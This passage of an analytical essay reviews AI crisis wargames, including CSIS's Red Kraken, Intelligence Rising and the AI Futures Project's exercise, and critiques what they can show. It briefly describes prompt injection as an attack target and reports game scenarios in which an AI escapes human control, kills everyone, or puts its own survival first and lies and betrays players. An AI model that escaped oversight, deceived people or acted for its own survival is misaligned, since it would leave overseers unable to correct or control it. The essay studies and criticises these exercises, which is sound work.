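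The rival model in the European script resembles Chinese models that already exist. CNAS (2026) describes releases around that year's Spring Festival from companies including Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba. The models had open weights and permissive licences, and access through the companies' own services cost a fraction of what American equivalents did. The timing is probably the least realistic part of the script, since the rival matches the leading model exactly and arrives in the middle of the crisis.

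If open-weight models instead catch up some months after the best closed ones, governments would get a warning period. They would see criminals misuse a closed model while its developer could still intervene, and would know roughly what a downloadable equivalent would later make possible. Restricting the closed model would then give defenders time to fix the systems most at risk, so officials would have a reason to act in the first turn even if they expect open-weight models to catch up in the second.

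Banning open-weight models would not restore the lost leverage either. If one country banned them, the files would still be available elsewhere, and criminals would be the least likely to obey the ban. Defenders such as Hugging Face would also lose access to the models.

### Red Kraken

CSIS's July 2026 wargame for members of Congress dealt with present-day AI and a crisis over Taiwan, not with AGI. It opened with China's armed forces holding their largest exercise yet around the island and effectively quarantining it. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need to move its forces. Beijing aimed to delay that movement and create domestic political pressure on the US administration.

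Five of the ten targets were traditional: ports, awareness of shipping, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were newer weaknesses, some of them created by AI. They were stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics planning software, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them.

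To win a target, a side had to place at least three more tokens on it than its opponent. CSIS has not published how many tokens each side held, so suppose that both have 20, and that China places its tokens knowing where the American ones are.

If the Americans put two tokens on every target, China needs five to win any one of them, so its 20 tokens can win four. The Americans win none, because they lead by only two on the six targets that China ignores.

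If the Americans put four tokens on each of five targets and leave the rest empty, China can win the five empty targets with three tokens each. It then has five tokens left, too few to win a defended target, which needs seven. It can still put two tokens on each of two defended targets, cutting the American lead there to two. China then wins five targets, the United States wins three, and nobody wins the other two. The Americans lose one more target than in the even spread, but they also win three, which may be better if those are the three they need most.

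China needs *d* + 3 tokens to successfully attack a target with *d* American tokens. When both sides have the same number of tokens, the weakest of the ten targets can never hold more than a tenth of the American stock. An attacker who knows which target that is always has enough tokens to attack it, unless the stocks are tiny. No arrangement of American tokens can protect every target, so the lawmakers had to choose which ones to lose.

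In the game, the American team first divided its defences between traditional infrastructure and the AI layer. The agent playing Beijing concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. In the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the information technology companies that connect shippers, carriers and terminals with the government. The military moves much of its equipment through contractors, so attacking these companies was a way to slow military shipments without attacking a base.

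In the third move, the Americans again defended broadly, and the agent attacked the AI-enabled logistics software they had left open, which forecasts demand, schedules cargo and decides what goes where. CSIS describes this as a shift from disrupting systems to corrupting the information people use to make decisions. Commanders can easily see that a port has stopped working, but they may not notice that their information about where cargo is has become false.

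CSIS argues that congestion from a three-day delay at a few terminals can spread to trucking, rail schedules, warehouses and military contracts. The delay also occupies senior officials while they try to work out whether Beijing is signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. The attacker in this game gains time and creates uncertainty without having to destroy anything permanently.

### How much of the result came from the rules

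CSIS concluded that each defensive choice revealed American priorities and let the attacker move towards whatever was less protected. Given the arithmetic above, any competent attacker would have done something like this. The agent's choice of gaps, first port disruption and then logistics software, is more informative because it reflects a view of what the American military depends on.

CSIS also said the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and supported this by comparing the agent's moves with those of two real groups of Chinese hackers. Volt Typhoon kept long-term access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, which CSIS says analysts read as preparation for a crisis. Silk Typhoon tried to enter companies in the information technology supply chain. But CSIS had trained the agent on documented Chinese operations, so we would expect its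 moves to resemble them. A harder test would withhold the most recent cases from the training material and check whether the agent came up with something like them.

The tokens also treat the ten targets as separate and equally hard to protect. In reality, a fix to widely used software can protect hundreds of sites at once, and a flaw in it can expose them all. CSIS's own account of port delays spreading to rail and trucking suggests that the targets are closely connected. CSIS also doesn't explain how it converted a lead in tokens into days of disruption.

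A bigger limitation is that, in CSIS's account, every American move was defensive. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes representatives weighing responses to attacks on American infrastructure. CSIS does not report them striking back, threatening to, or talking to Beijing. An agent that faces no retaliation has little reason to hold back, whereas a real Chinese leadership would have to consider that closing West Coast ports for days during a Taiwan crisis could bring the United States into a war.

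George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a different way to use AI as the adversary. In its wargame, an AI system played Russia in an Arctic conflict against a team of fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The designers required the system to make one unified Russian decision each turn, which could include several actions, and to weigh strategic goals against the risk of escalation and pressures inside Russian institutions. This approach would suit a game about whether an adversary attacks at all, while Red Kraken is better suited to finding out where an attack would do damage once the adversary has decided on it.

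The recommendations that followed came from CSIS, not the lawmakers. Jensen and Harding, who wrote the account, want Congress to fund games with AI agents across the cybersecurity agency, the intelligence community, the Pentagon and the transport agencies. They also propose that Congress work with think tanks such as CSIS to test the relevant parts of a bill against an AI opponent during drafting. One game is weak evidence for such a large programme, and CSIS would be an obvious candidate to run it.

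Their other proposals depend less on how realistic the agent is. They want the government to map the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems that support a military mobilisation, and they want federal contracts to require procedures for working by hand when the software fails. Both would help in an ordinary software failure, or in an attack on targets that the agent never tried.

### A sudden Chinese lead

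RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario is also about China and cyber operations. Girven named it in 2025 as one of the scenarios due for an after-action report. According to automated summaries of that report, dated March 2026, six groups played it, and the crisis is a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations. These summaries are too unreliable to establish what the players concluded, but the premise is interesting in itself because it concerns a lead in capability rather than an attack.

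Officials in that position would have to decide how to respond to an ability that China might not have used. Their situation seems similar to the first turn of Two Moonshots, in which Predd and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action. That belief seems harder to justify for cyber operations than for AGI, because defenders can fix a software flaw once they know about it, and they can also use AI to find flaws. A Chinese lead might shrink within months as American models improved and companies repaired their systems.

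Even a short lead could matter a great deal at the wrong moment. Red Kraken's attacker wanted only a few days of confusion while China moved against Taiwan, so it would not matter if the advantage disappeared by the following spring. The sensible response is probably to shorten the lead by repairing the most important systems first, and to avoid provoking a crisis while it lasts. Striking at China's AI programme would bring forward the confrontation in which the lead is useful.

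RAND researchers have also studied the problem without a game. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) say that nobody knows exactly what AI-enabled cyber operations will be able to do, or when. They argue that governments should still expect malicious actors to use AI in attacks, and should settle in advance how they will make decisions about preventing or limiting the damage. The European officials, who had just experienced the lack of agreed crisis thresholds, wanted a specific form of this preparation.

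### The objection that this is an old script

Sean Lawson, a critic of American cybersecurity policy, thinks such rehearsals repeat a story Washington has heard for thirty years. *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026) responds to an October news report that AI companies were preparing internally for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies reportedly expected it within 6 to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, and were hurrying to educate members of Congress.

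Lawson describes a story in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. News media then treat the scenario as evidence for the threat, on the grounds that such serious people are worried about it.

Lawson criticizes the companies, but some of the same criticism applies to RAND's series. RAND's information-warfare games date from around the start of the period Lawson has in mind, and its case for the AGI series also assumes that policy will follow crises. The European officials went further, discussing how to use the attention, money and political will their crisis brought to make lasting preparations.

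That last idea is reasonable in a real emergency, when a government can see which systems failed and direct money to them. It is risky after an exercise, because the scripted attack includes only the systems the organisers thought of.

The European scenario and Red Kraken fit Lawson's pattern less well than the companies' rehearsals do. The European scenario did not include a collapse of power and water, and the officials spent part of their time discussing whether they were in a crisis. The worst reported port disruption in Red Kraken lasted about five days. Moderate scenarios like these let officials practice judging how serious a threat is, which is a large part of what Lawson thinks the public debate gets wrong.

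### When players defend and when they attack

The table sets the exercises beside Two Moonshots. Cyber Surprise is not in it, since its players' conclusions are not clear enough to compare.

| Exercise | Who had the dangerous AI | What players favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | Several states and groups | Early warning above all; divided on whether to restrict models or pursue particular actors |
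| European exercises, turn 1 | Criminals, using a model that one company controlled | Independent evaluation and better information from the developer |
| European exercises, turn 2 | Anyone who downloaded the model | New concern about monitoring and safeguards on open-weight models |
| Red Kraken | The Chinese state | Broad defence, the only kind of move that CSIS reports |
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese programme and an American company, both making claims about AGI | Aggressive action, among players who believed in a first-mover advantage |

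Players wanted resilience when many people already had the dangerous capability and nobody could take it back. They were readier for aggressive action when a single rival seemed about to gain a lasting advantage. Players in Robot Insurgency divided similarly, depending on whom they blamed. Five scenarios by different organisers can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since using force requires a target and a reason to act quickly.

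It also suggests that officials in a real case should first ask how many people have the capability and whether anyone can still withdraw it. Officials would gain nothing by threatening one government over a model that criminals everywhere had downloaded. If they concentrated on defence while one company could still switch the model off, they would miss their best option.

Biological and cyber threats also differ once an AI model has spread. An attacker can carry out a cyberattack almost entirely with software, so once the model is freely available, defenders can only protect the targets and find the culprits. A biological weapon also requires physical materials, equipment and a workspace, which governments can still control or monitor, as the Ottawa report recommended. Players in Viral Uplift who thought AI could not be contained therefore had the option of restricting these physical inputs,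 which an open-weight release would not remove.

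## Games that play out a race to AGI over several years

In two games, teams compete to build AGI over months or years of simulated time and largely cause the crisis themselves, whereas RAND's players respond to a crisis that the organisers wrote in advance, and their advice does not change what happens next. One of the two is Intelligence Rising, which Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) presents as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions about AI. The other is the AI Futures Project's exercise, which starts partway through the story of *AI 2027*.

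### The rules of Intelligence Rising

A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, and usually has 8 to 12 players. They form four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) describes the version that three of the designers used for 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

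The teams race towards what the designers call "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They work through a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. At the fourth and last level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or a broad set of AI services.

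Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. It also has a research capacity, which represents its scientists, data and computing power. All the teams share a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

A turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Players can invent any policy action and can keep their actions or research secret. The turn below is invented, but most of its moves are examples from the paper.

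| Team | Two policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Grants more visas to AI researchers; asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons |
| China | Invests in chip manufacturing; secretly hacks Alphabet to copy its research | AI safety |
| Alphabet | Opens research centres in Europe and Africa; hires scientists away from Tencent | Next level of the language lane, in secret |
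| Tencent | Funds university scholarships; recruits through its video games | Next level of the trial-and-error lane |

The facilitator then works out all the results together. For the hack, the facilitator weighs China's cyber power against Alphabet's and rolls dice. If it succeeds, only the Chinese team finds out, and Alphabet plans its next turn believing it still has a secret lead. Research can also depend on luck. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version in which a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it had put into a project.

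A successful project makes new products possible, and these bring "concerns", harms that the designers attached to particular uses of AI. Global stability falls when nobody deals with these concerns. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice for an American presidential election, accounting for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll usually decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each one rolls, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If three teams each had a 70 percent chance of a safe system, the chance that all three were safe would be about 34 percent. A close race is therefore dangerous even if no team is especially careless.

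### What happened in 43 games

Races often ended in conflict. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that war never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

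In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the option of waiting. No team chose to delay over imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks and had discussed them in character. The format probably encourages this risk-taking. The game ends soon after deployment, so a team gains little by waiting, and players face no real consequences if they wipe out humanity. Games went better when players paused AI development earlier, although the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

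Agreements were rare and fragile. When the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway. Hurried talks near the end mostly failed. The best outcomes followed years of building trust and a treaty with strict verification.

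Cybersecurity often decided who won. Teams stole trained models or research secrets in game after game, often without the victim noticing, and some players learned only at the end that they had lost their lead. Pooling two teams' defences helped but did not guarantee safety. Players seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than military force, and they could build up cyber power in secret.

Company and national interests clashed mainly on the American side. American companies often wanted something in return for helping their government, such as favourable regulation, and they acted behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did. They also told governments how important AI safety was but spent little on it. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitators had told them they were separate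 teams.

That last observation may reflect the players more than China. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. None of the 35 games with a listed location was held in China.

### How the facilitators reached their conclusions

The three facilitators did not count how often each pattern occurred. They filled in a form after 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of all the games. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a file of their own forms. Each facilitator then answered three questions alone, including which storylines and behaviours kept recurring. They grouped all the answers on a virtual noticeboard and discussed them. Phrases such as "quite a few games" are therefore based on memory, and for most games the facilitators had no form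 to check.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this method. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had shared lessons for years, so their memories are not independent. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Their players tended to be young, well educated and affluent. At least 39 of the games included somebody who worked in AI development or governance or was training to. The three think this made play more realistic, but it also means many players probably already shared the designers' worries.

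The game's mix of companies is also dated. Large companies such as Alphabet lead the race, and start-ups appear only as sudden shocks, although the authors accept that start-ups were producing some of the best AI by 2024.

Running the game made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries. They had noticed that players acting as China tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. But these players were mostly Western volunteers, so their caution is poor evidence of how Beijing would behave.

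### A session in Paris

In the Paris session that TIME watched, the players' choices and the designers' assumptions both shaped events. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips.

The game had reached 2026, and a run of breakthroughs had put human-level AI within reach by 2027. None of the teams spent anything on safety that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that if they avoided a war, an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, and suggested that they work together, but they kept racing. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws, escaped human control and eventually killed everyone with nanotechnology.

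The players chose the embargo, the neglect of safety and the deployment, but the moderator and the rules determined that the embargo made an invasion more likely, that human-level AI could arrive by 2027, and what an unsafe model would do. The session is therefore some evidence that a dozen former officials, academics and AI researchers will race even after a direct warning, but no evidence about whether real AI would behave like the model that killed them in the game. TIME does not report which team the former officials were on, so it is unclear whether people with government experience were more cautious than the others.

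Gruetzemacher told the magazine that he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A disastrous ending suits that purpose better than a dull one.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. In the version on its website, play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any person, and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. The project starts there because it considers everything after that point in its scenario much harder to predict, and because it thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a big way before then.

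Omega Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* advertises a later session in Montreal, whose scenario begins in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Players represent the American government, the leading company's managers and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a session of three to four hours covers at most eight turns, or two years.

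In this game, AI is a character with its own aims, whereas in Intelligence Rising it is something the teams build. AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing this character in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Dice determined the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, and it became more capable every round. A person in this role can bargain, lie and wait for the right moment, which the silent agents in Robot Insurgency could not do.

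Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be, which could make the game too optimistic. But a player who draws a selfish AI will eagerly look for ways to betray everyone, since that is the fun of the part, and this could make the game too pessimistic.

The project says most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have reached a third world war. Sometimes the governments react so slowly that they cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in only some runs.

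The game's setup made some of these results likely. It opens just after China has stolen a model, so some hacking afterwards is to be expected. Adler reports that AI advances at the pace set in *AI 2027*, so players will usually face a superintelligence unless they stop its development. The scenario drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, and this exercise took its opening and pace from the scenario, so agreement between the two provides little independent support for either.

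The project says many participants have found the exercise useful for thinking about how AGI might go, and Adler's title describes a change of mind. Both accounts come from people already engaged with the subject, and the project has not published how many players left unconvinced.

### Few serving officials have demonstrably played

Neither group has published a count of serving officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do list the kinds of groups that played their 43 games:

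| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Other | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |

None of the categories is for governments, though the three games marked "other" could include a public body, and individual officials could have joined a course or a think tank's session. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration. The Paris players included former officials, but no serving official is known to have played Intelligence Rising.

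The AI Futures Project says its players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as journalists and congressional staffers, but it doesn't say how many were staffers. A listing by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says the exercise has reached more than 200 people, "including experts and policymakers", without saying who counts as a policymaker. Other groups adapt the game, as Sentient Futures did for people in the animal welfare movement, so the project's own figures miss some players. Congressional staffers can influence a bill or a budget, but they would not advise the president in a crisis.

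Serving officials took part in Jake Sullivan's classified White House sessions. According to TIME, they came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce and from the offices of the president's science adviser and the Director of National Intelligence. Sullivan won't say how the sessions ended.

### A rule that produces its own result

One of the main lessons Gruetzemacher and colleagues have for policymakers is that governments will keep falling behind AI companies unless they act early. They report that this happened in most games, and they write that they designed the game so that companies would "race ahead" and create problems for governments unless governments acted first.

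A government can take only two policy actions each turn, while companies climbing the technology tree create more and larger concerns as they go. If one new concern appeared in the first turn, two in the second and four in the third, and each took one action to fix, a government that did nothing else would keep up for two turns and leave two concerns unsolved in the third. An American team that also spent an action on winning the election would fall behind in the second turn. In the actual games, global stability typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of unaddressed concerns and partly because of hostile acts between the United States and China.

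The designers sensibly limited players' actions because leaders have limited attention. But a government has thousands of officials working at once, and two actions in two years is only a guess at how scarce their attention is. That guess is part of the reason players fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also blame the players, who often struggled to invent good policies, and they may well be right. Their 43 games can't separate the two explanations, because the core rules stayed essentially the same throughout.

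RAND's fixed script has a similar weakness, but it is easier to see because anyone reading the second briefing knows the organisers wrote it. In a game with rules, the same kind of assumption appears as a consequence of the players' actions, so they may find it more convincing than they should.

The designers could test this rule by giving governments two actions a turn in half of their games and six in the other half. If governments with six actions kept up, the limit would mostly explain why governments usually fall behind. If they still fell behind, the cause would more likely be the players' decisions or some other rule, such as how fast companies advance, which the designers could vary next.

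## What the exercises can and cannot show

Smith and colleagues base their case for games partly on "What Can You Learn from a Game?", a 1996 book chapter by Edward Parson, an environmental policy scholar then at Harvard. Parson also set limits on what anyone should conclude from a game, which rule out some of what officials would most like to learn about AGI.

### Finding the question nobody asked

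According to *Parson* (2007), a post on a wargaming blog, Parson considered four uses of games: running experiments, teaching decision-makers, prompting new ideas, and combining knowledge from different fields. He thought games were best at prompting new ideas. He found them unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions.

Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, gives an example from Thomas Schelling of a military exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. During play, a planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can burn. This was useful whether or not the exercise was realistic, because once somebody had thought of kerosene, anyone could check how much the city had.

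Some of RAND's findings can be checked outside the exercise. Players in Robot Insurgency said that foreign companies make many of the robots in the United States, which an official can check against import records. If the players are right, it doesn't matter that RAND picked them or that the story was far-fetched.

Players in Robot Insurgency said the United States had not worked out how to find compromised machines and shut them down. Even if a plan exists, the government has a problem when the officials who would need it have never heard of it.

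The case for exercises as training is weaker. Parson objected that teaching through a simulation assumes its design contains true and important insights that the players lack. A flight simulator meets that condition because engineers know how the aircraft behaves. Nobody knows how an AGI crisis would unfold, so players can't learn that from a script. They can practise skills that don't depend on the script, such as admitting to a president what they don't know, but no organiser appears to have tested whether the exercises improve these skills.

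### Probabilities and remedies

Parson says that these methods can't be used for prediction or hypothesis testing, and that trying to do either is likely to cause serious errors. An exercise can't show how probable its scenario is, because players accept the premise before they start.

Games can't show which response would work, either. If every group recommended isolating data centres, that would be good evidence that officials like the idea, but not that isolation would stop the AI agents.

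RAND is inconsistent about what its games can show. Smith and colleagues don't yet judge which policies are best, but the programme's web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, already says that the games let people "test strategies". Players can test a strategy only by hearing what colleagues think is wrong with it. This feedback is useful, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean more.

Parson also warns that the vividness of games makes people too confident in the lessons they draw. He adds that decision-makers are also too confident in the lessons they draw from real crises, which are likewise few and complicated. His main remedy is a long debriefing in which players question whether the problem was realistic and whether its lessons apply elsewhere. RAND's players reconsider their own advice, but Smith and colleagues describe no step in which players criticise the scenario itself. Even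 ten minutes spent discussing which parts of the scenario could not happen would give readers something to weigh against the findings.

### Who plays

RAND staff have argued about the weaknesses of crisis games for six decades. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts on the subject in 1964, and Levine republished them in 1991 because he thought the issues still mattered. Parson's list of common complaints, which draws partly on Levine's memos, includes exaggerated claims, arbitrary assumptions, unverifiable data and poor documentation.

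Hand-picked players are an obvious weakness of the AGI series. Smith and colleagues reply that they wanted a mix of technical and non-technical people like the one that would make policy in a real crisis. Parson would partly agree, since he thinks an exercise is likely to be only as good as its participants. Their reply is a good defence when the aim is to find overlooked questions, because one expert's remark can be enough, but it does little to justify a phrase such as "participants favored", which readers will take as a sign of what officials in general would want.

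RAND's history suggests that much can depend on who plays. In the early 1950s its mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about what nuclear weapons meant for war, and they built some of the first political-military simulations to study the question. Emery (2021) found in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. But the two groups' games may also have differed. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) cite Emery in *Human vs. Machine* for the finding that replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use.

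A more recent RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), examines how business and civil society could help manage the risks of advanced AI. It draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews with practitioners and a literature review. It recommends that AI developers and cloud companies have separate risk teams, with formal routes for raising an alarm. Smaller companies could start by making one executive responsible for AI and listing where they use it. Insurers, investors and large customers could reward safe developers, while employers and unions could plan for retraining. The main findings include nothing like the counterattacks on rogue AI or the back channel to China that occupied the simulated cabinet in RAND's Principals Committee exercises.

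Much of this contrast comes from the question, since a study of what companies can do will produce advice for companies, whoever plays. The Day After format similarly steers players toward government action. Someone playing the secretary of state will recommend what a secretary of state can do, so the resulting list of needs will leave out most of what an insurer or a union could contribute. Cibralic and colleagues think governments alone are unlikely to manage these risks in time. If they are right, that omission is serious. To measure how much the players matter, RAND would have to give officials and company executives the same scenario and questions.

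### Scripts and facilitators

Parson's extreme example of a script steering its audience is the set of naval wargames that Japanese organisers rigged before the battle of Midway in 1942. The results helped mislead senior commanders into approving the attack. Nothing suggests that the AGI organisers have done anything similar, but even honest organisers steer their audience by deciding what the briefing includes. Viral Uplift, for example, opened with the virus already spreading.

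Smith and colleagues' answer is to vary the story in later runs and look for needs that recur across scenarios. But each scenario presents advisers with an acute AI crisis and asks what to tell the president, so a demand for faster analysis and ready-made plans could recur for that reason alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings of their Ottawa workshop preliminary and invite suggestions for improving them.

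Facilitators can influence a discussion without meaning to. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China. That agreement would mean much less if the facilitator had asked each group "What do we tell Beijing?" than if the players had raised the idea themselves. Smith and colleagues rightly describe the facilitator's job as drawing out responses, but their report does not show who raised each idea first.

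### Notes, runs and closed doors

A recording would settle that question, and RAND has built a game around one before. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) wanted to study hypotheses about superpower crises. They concluded that, unlike an ordinary political-military game, theirs needed a system for recording play for later analysis and a design that let them change key variables and run the game again. In the AGI series, RAND's internal reviewers can question the analysts' findings, but outsiders can't sort the notes themselves.

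The number of runs limits what anyone can conclude from the phrase "in all exercises". If RAND's groups were a random sample of all the groups it might have invited, and four out of four raised a point, the share of all such groups that would raise it could still be as low as 47 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With ten out of ten, the share would be at least 74 percent, and with 26 out of 26, at least 89 percent. Small samples can also make common concerns look rare. Three-quarters of groups could be inclined to raise a point that came up in only one of four sessions, such as the need for communications the attacker had not compromised.

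Sytsma's report on economic disruption pools 26 games, so chance is a smaller problem there, although the games are split between two scenarios. Running more games does not reduce bias, however. If RAND keeps inviting people who think AI is important, more games will only measure those people's opinions more precisely. Girven calls the reports "a growing body of evidence" on human reasoning, which is fair if readers remember that the reasoning is that of the people invited.

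Confidentiality makes all of this harder to check. Smith and colleagues publish neither the players' names nor a transcript. The best reason for this, which Parson gives, is that people take more risks with half-formed ideas when nobody will quote them. A serving official might not discuss an attack on China if they could be quoted. But organisers can protect players and still release evidence. Lamparth and colleagues published their data, code and materials, leaving out only what would violate the players' privacy. RAND could similarly publish anonymised notes.

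### Two controlled games

Some researchers have run crisis games as experiments, randomly assigning players or teams to different versions of the story. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, describes two tabletop exercises from early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, whose small ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. Jensen and colleagues invented the countries so that players' opinions of real ones would influence them less.

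Players were randomly assigned to two groups that received the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far the rival had built AI into its military and intelligence systems. Purple State then escalated over three rounds regardless of what the players did, from a standoff to limited missile strikes and finally to attacks on Green State's airfields, radars and satellites. Players chose their responses from a list of 24 options.

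Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to the mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, to how forceful they were on average, or to the players' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, players who knew chose limited strikes, while those who did not chose a harder conventional response.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but 29 players are far too few to support that claim. If 4 of 14 players in one group had chosen a military strike and 9 of 15 in the other, the rate would have doubled, yet the difference would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. The one clear difference could also be due to chance. If the researchers made six such comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, they would have about a one in four chance of at least one "significant" result by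 luck. Each group also talked in its own room with a facilitator, so one persuasive person could have swayed the whole group. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they need more players, more versions of the briefing and more people from outside the United States.

Lamparth and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Stanford, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the president during a standoff between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers randomly assigned whether a new AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy, and whether its crew had a lot of training or little. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Whether China then wanted to escalate or keep things as they were was also random.

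The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on what the teams chose, but China's attitude did. Each comparison had about 24 teams per side, so this is better evidence than the CSIS result, though a small effect could still have gone undetected. The teams' own temperament may also have mattered. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94 percent did so in the second, compared with 65 percent of the teams that had first tried to calm the situation.

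Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models play the game in place of people, which would be a cheap way to run it hundreds of times. For between 9 and 16 of the 21 available actions, the models chose the action about as often as the experts did. But the simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and telling a model that the players were all "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. Those models are now years out of date and current ones may do much better, so an organiser who wants to use them in place of officials should repeat the comparison.

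Both experiments were about military AI, one about software that supports intelligence and command and the other about a weapon, so neither shows how leaders would react to a rival with AGI. Both also lack the main strength of RAND's format, because players who have to choose from a menu can't suggest their own ideas, such as looking for kerosene. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only how a change in the briefing affects people's choices, not whether those choices would work.

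RAND could still run such an experiment on AGI. Its fixed script is a weakness in other respects, but it suits an experiment because every group faces the same events. In one year RAND ran slightly more sessions than Stanford had teams, but spread them over nine scenarios. If it ran one scenario 48 times and told a randomly chosen half of the groups who was behind the attack, it could test whether knowing the culprit leads officials to choose less drastic measures.

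### Who pays, and whose expectations

Smith and colleagues list eight sources of the philanthropic gifts that helped pay for the Robot Insurgency study, including Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have funded work on catastrophic risks from AI for years. According to the report, donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

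That statement does not cover the choice of subject. Donors who worry about AGI can pay for exercises on it, and officials will then spend two hours on AGI instead of something else, without any donor influencing the conclusions.

A related criticism is that AGI scenarios spread the AI industry's expectations among officials, but few named critics have said this about these exercises. Sean Lawson's complaint about catastrophe stories was aimed at the companies' own rehearsals. Jensen, Atalan and Macias told the national security community to "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, and to drop other "technology-related threat inflation", but they were not writing about RAND's series. Jensen later co-wrote the account of Red Kraken, so he evidently does not think every alarming AI scenario is inflated.

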